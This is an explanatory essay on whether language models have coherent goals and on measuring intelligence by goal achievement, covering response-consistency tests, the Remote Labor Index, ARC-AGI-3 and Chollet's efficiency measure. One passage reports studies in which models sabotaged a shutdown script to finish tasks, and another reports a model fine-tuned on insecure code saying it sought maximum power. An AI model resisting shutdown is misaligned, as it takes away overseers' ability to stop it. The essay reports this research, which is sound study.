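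A utility function should also predict choices the model hasn't made yet. For example, a model that would rather give £100 to a hospital than to a school should still choose the hospital if the gift to the hospital rises to £200. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) improved models' preferred options in this way, and models at every level of ability often failed to choose the improved version. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models' stated preferences didn't predict how they behaved on real tasks.

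These results are compatible with a better fit in larger models, since a person can answer a long questionnaire consistently and still behave quite differently from her answers. But to predict what a model will do, a fitted utility function has to work on new options and in real tasks, and so far the evidence is against that.

### Asking recent models the same question twenty times

Graham and colleagues tried to find contradictions that neither indifference nor ambiguity could explain. Ambiguous instructions can mislead researchers about a model's goals. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that this behaviour mostly disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority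 over the problems.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with clear or important answers, such as whether it is safe to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, so that answers went into different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold both. From the share $p_k$ of answers in each group, they calculated an effective number of positions:

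$$e^{H}, \quad \text{where } H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

This number is 1 if all 20 answers agree, about 1.2 if 19 agree and one differs, and 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions.

The tests covered 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from 2026. The average was 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

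The results were very different for models that researchers had trained to misbehave, usually on a narrow set of examples. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 who it was, it identified itself the same way all 20 times. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. When they asked this version about goals its developers hadn't intended, one answer was that it strove for maximum power, and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place. Another version, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to mention him when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?"

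Some of this inconsistency may reflect lost ability. The two least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. But other inconsistent versions didn't lose any points. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics.

Graham and colleagues don't claim that their test proves the frontier models coherent. They chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and companies often train their models to answer such questions in a particular way. They also tested what models say, not what they do, and switched off reasoning in most of the models that have it. Still, a single answer from one of these models is a good guide to its next answer to the same question. This isn't true of the model trained on insecure code. An observer who read only its answer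 about power and concluded that it had a stable goal of gaining power would often be wrong about what it said next.

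## Whether intelligence should be measured by goals achieved

We can give a language model a goal and see whether it succeeds, even if we don't know what the model wants or whether it wants anything. Most tests of AI and of animals work this way. Critics reply that success at someone else's goals is a poor measure of intelligence, or at best a partial one.

### A goal and a judge

A goal gives success a definite meaning. It is hard to say whether a crow handled a box cleverly, but easy to see whether it got the food out. We can give a child or a robot the same box and compare. Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, adds that scoring only performance doesn't favour any way of building a system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a person can.) Researchers who disagree about whether to use neural networks or logical rules can still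 test both kinds of system on the same task.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues applied this idea to paid work in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

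When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its November 2026 model, gives that model's score as 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Comparing these scores doesn't require a theory of how the models work.

However, the briefs didn't state the whole goal. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that detailed checklists often weren't enough, because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. So they asked the evaluators to judge the work as a whole, and the evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Part of the goal was therefore to meet the evaluators' shared standard for good work.

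### Low scores that don't show inability

A low score may mean only that the test-taker had no reason to try. Tolman and Honzik could check this by putting food in the maze, which revealed how much their unrewarded rats had already learned.

Motivation is harder to allow for when comparing species, because nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat. In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed testing each species at many levels of hunger. If the fish do worse than the rats at every level, a difference in hunger probably isn't the reason, but if they catch up at some level, hunger may well explain why they did worse at others.

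Everitt's block-building tests showed that AI models can also achieve less than their abilities allow. They can fall short for other reasons too. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

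The ARC Prize Foundation later did something close to Bitterman's experiment with GPT-6 Astra, varying the model's reasoning effort rather than an animal's hunger. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's own memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including no reasoning. Lack of effort therefore can't explain most of the shortfall in the standard set-up.

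The way a test presents a task can hide ability as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being given the rules, though its preview version had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 itself. This comparison is loose because the official score came from harder games and some of the spatial logic couldn't be put into text. But it is another reason to think a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

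### Which goals count, and how much

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. The same basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose.

A tester who wants a single score has to choose the goals and decide how much each counts. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58.7% on a test of scientific research and 67.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% and 57.2%, respectively. If the tests count equally, Opus 5.5 leads by about half a point. If the research test counts for 60% of the total, GPT-6 Astra leads 63.7% to 62.3%.

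The Remote Labor Index involves a similar choice. Its main score is the share of projects an agent completes, but Mazeika and colleagues also add up what those projects cost. An agent that completes twenty \$200 projects gets a higher main score than one that completes a single \$10,000 project, but earns less money.

A useful measure of intelligence has to give some problems more weight than others. Suppose that each of four boxes may or may not contain a piece of cheese, and that all 16 arrangements count equally. A rat that opens two boxes will find one piece on average, however it uses what it saw in the first box to choose the second, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Intelligence helps only if some arrangements are more likely than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple problems, though which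 problems count as simple depends on the choice of reference machine. The Remote Labor Index gives more weight to problems that people pay to have solved.

A poor choice of test can do harm because researchers will work towards whatever it rewards. Rohrer writes that "a benchmark implies a goal". He imagines a company that judges itself by its number of reported injuries and could get a perfect score if nobody worked. He also notes that rats sometimes weigh risks and rewards better than people do. On a scale based only on maximising reward, a machine with a rodent's intelligence might therefore rank above one with human-level intelligence.

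Pinker's argument still allows some general comparisons. If one agent does better than another at every goal a tester might reasonably choose, how we weight the goals doesn't matter. Fable 5.2 comes close to meeting this condition against its predecessor, Fable 5.1, because it scores higher on every test for which Anthropic's table lists both. Between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which does better overall depends on what we want the model to do.

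### How cheaply a system acquires skill

A model that does better than another at every task may not be more intelligent, because it may have had far more practice. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill.

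His measure takes account of what a system knew about a task at the start (its priors), what it learned about the task from practice (its experience), and how far the final test goes beyond that practice (the generalisation difficulty). Leaving out an average over different courses of practice, each task on which the system reaches a required level of skill contributes

$$\text{value of the task} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

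and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures the quantities in the fraction as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and a value of 1. One starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores $0.6/0.3 = 2$. The other has already trained on thousands of similar games, so it starts with priors of 0.5, needs experience of only 0.1, and scores $0.6/0.6 = 1$. The second system learned the new game faster, but it scores lower because it had less left to learn.

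This measure deals well with skill that comes from extra training data or built-in knowledge, but it doesn't replace goals, because someone still has to choose the tasks, how much each one counts and the level of skill required. Testers also can't calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest solution to every task.

Chollet's concern about training data has proved justified. In his earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newer games, explains how developers could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train models on them. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned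 colours. This suggests the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

### Games with no stated goal

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win a level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

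A player gets a higher score for using fewer actions. For each completed level, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2,$$

where the human figure comes from a good but not exceptional player. The score has a cap, so that an agent can't gain much from a trick that wins in two moves. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25)/15 = 0.15$, or 15%.

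When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The table compares these official best scores with scores in the standard set-up. For the last three models, the standard set-up scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
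| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up but loses to it on the highest scores, so the ranking depends on the software around the model as well as on the goals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet allows general features that are open to every customer, but not software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. There is good reason to exclude such software. With software that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, which suggests that much of the higher score reflects the researchers' intelligence.

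Dividing the credit is harder in other cases. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that is built on a freely available model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition. As it plays, it saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and reusable code in files. Nobody trained it on the test games, so it has to discover each game's rules itself, but Frieder designed the way it works for this competition. Under Chollet's formula, that design would count among the system's priors.

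The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't include priors, however. It counts only actions during the game, so it captures part of what Chollet means by experience but leaves out training. The foundation tries to limit the advantage of training by making the private games unlike the public ones. The score also ignores how much money the model's thinking costs. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about \$19,000 for 55 games. That is roughly \$340 a game, compared with about \$13 for each game a human tester attempted, before bonuses.

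Unlike the Remote Labor Index, the games test whether an agent can work out what it is supposed to achieve. But they still use goals to measure intelligence. The designers fixed the winning conditions, the foundation told the models "Your goal is to win", and the human testers earned an extra $5 for each game they completed. A player who arranged the squares into a beautiful pattern instead of trying to win would score zero. ARC Prize describes the goals as closed-ended and doesn't claim that Astra's score makes it an AGI.

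### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang's definition of intelligence relies even less on goal achievement than Chollet's. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and computing power. New problems can arise at any time and may be unlike any it has met before. It has to respond before it has considered everything relevant, and it adapts by using past experience to deal with these problems.

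A courier could plan routes with either of two programs. The calculating program has a complete map and always finds the shortest route by the same method. The learning program starts with a poor map and improves it after every delay. The courier may deliver far more parcels with the calculating program in the first month, but by Wang's definition only the learning program shows intelligence. This difference matters in practice when a bridge closes and nobody updates the map, because the calculating program will keep choosing routes over the bridge, while the learning program can use the delay to correct its map.

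Wang's definition still includes goals. *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his book, describes such a system as achieving goals by taking actions. Some goals come from outside the system, like an animal's inborn drives or a user's instructions, and the system derives others as means to these. A derived goal can outlast the goal it came from, which Wang calls goal alienation. For example, someone may take up the piano to please her parents and keep playing when she no longer does it for them. Wang thinks this will happen in any truly intelligent system, because it can't always keep track of why it adopted each goal. He attributes people's love of music and games to goal alienation.

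If Wang is right, a test with a fixed goal may underrate a system that has moved on to other goals. But we also need a goal to distinguish adapting from just changing. A program that sends the courier by a random route every day changes constantly without adapting. We can tell that the learning program is adapting because its deliveries get faster. A tester who follows Wang would still have to decide what counts as success.

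### Profiles of abilities

Another approach measures abilities and treats tasks only as evidence of them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total. The list is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many designers of IQ tests use. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this definition compares a machine with an educated individual, while the Remote Labor Index compares it with the combined skills of many specialists.

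Google DeepMind's framework also divides intelligence into faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's results on each with those of a sample of people.

A profile can help explain why a system fails by showing weaknesses that a total score hides. Suppose a model gets full marks for nine of Hendrycks's ten abilities and none for storing long-term memories. Its total is 90%, which sounds nearly human, but a colleague who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle in most jobs.

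Still, nobody can observe working memory directly, so a tester might ask someone to repeat a list of digits backwards, a task with a goal and a right answer. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests give a fair estimate of an ability. This may not hold for AI systems. In ARC Prize's results, an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although people without special training can solve both. Memory settings may account for some of this gap, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, anyone who applies a human profile to a machine needs separate evidence that each test measures the same ability in both.

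### Choosing the problem

In all these tests, someone other than the test-taker decides what is worth doing. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interacting with people, although freelancers often have to ask a client what they want. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover what counts as winning, but doesn't have to decide whether winning is worthwhile. The baby that Weaver and Veitas describe would get credit for building a tower of cups, but not for developing an interest in stacking them.

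A tester could give people or AI systems a year and a laboratory, set no goal, and judge what they produced. Universities do something like this when they examine a doctoral thesis on a topic the student chose. But the examiners need a standard for which topics were worth choosing, so this test would also depend on goals, in this case the examiners' own. They would probably agree with each other less often than the Remote Labor Index's evaluators, who could compare the work with a brief and a professional's version.

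Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the designers again decide what counts as winning, a high score will show that a system can invent ways to reach a given goal, but not whether it can find a goal worth pursuing.
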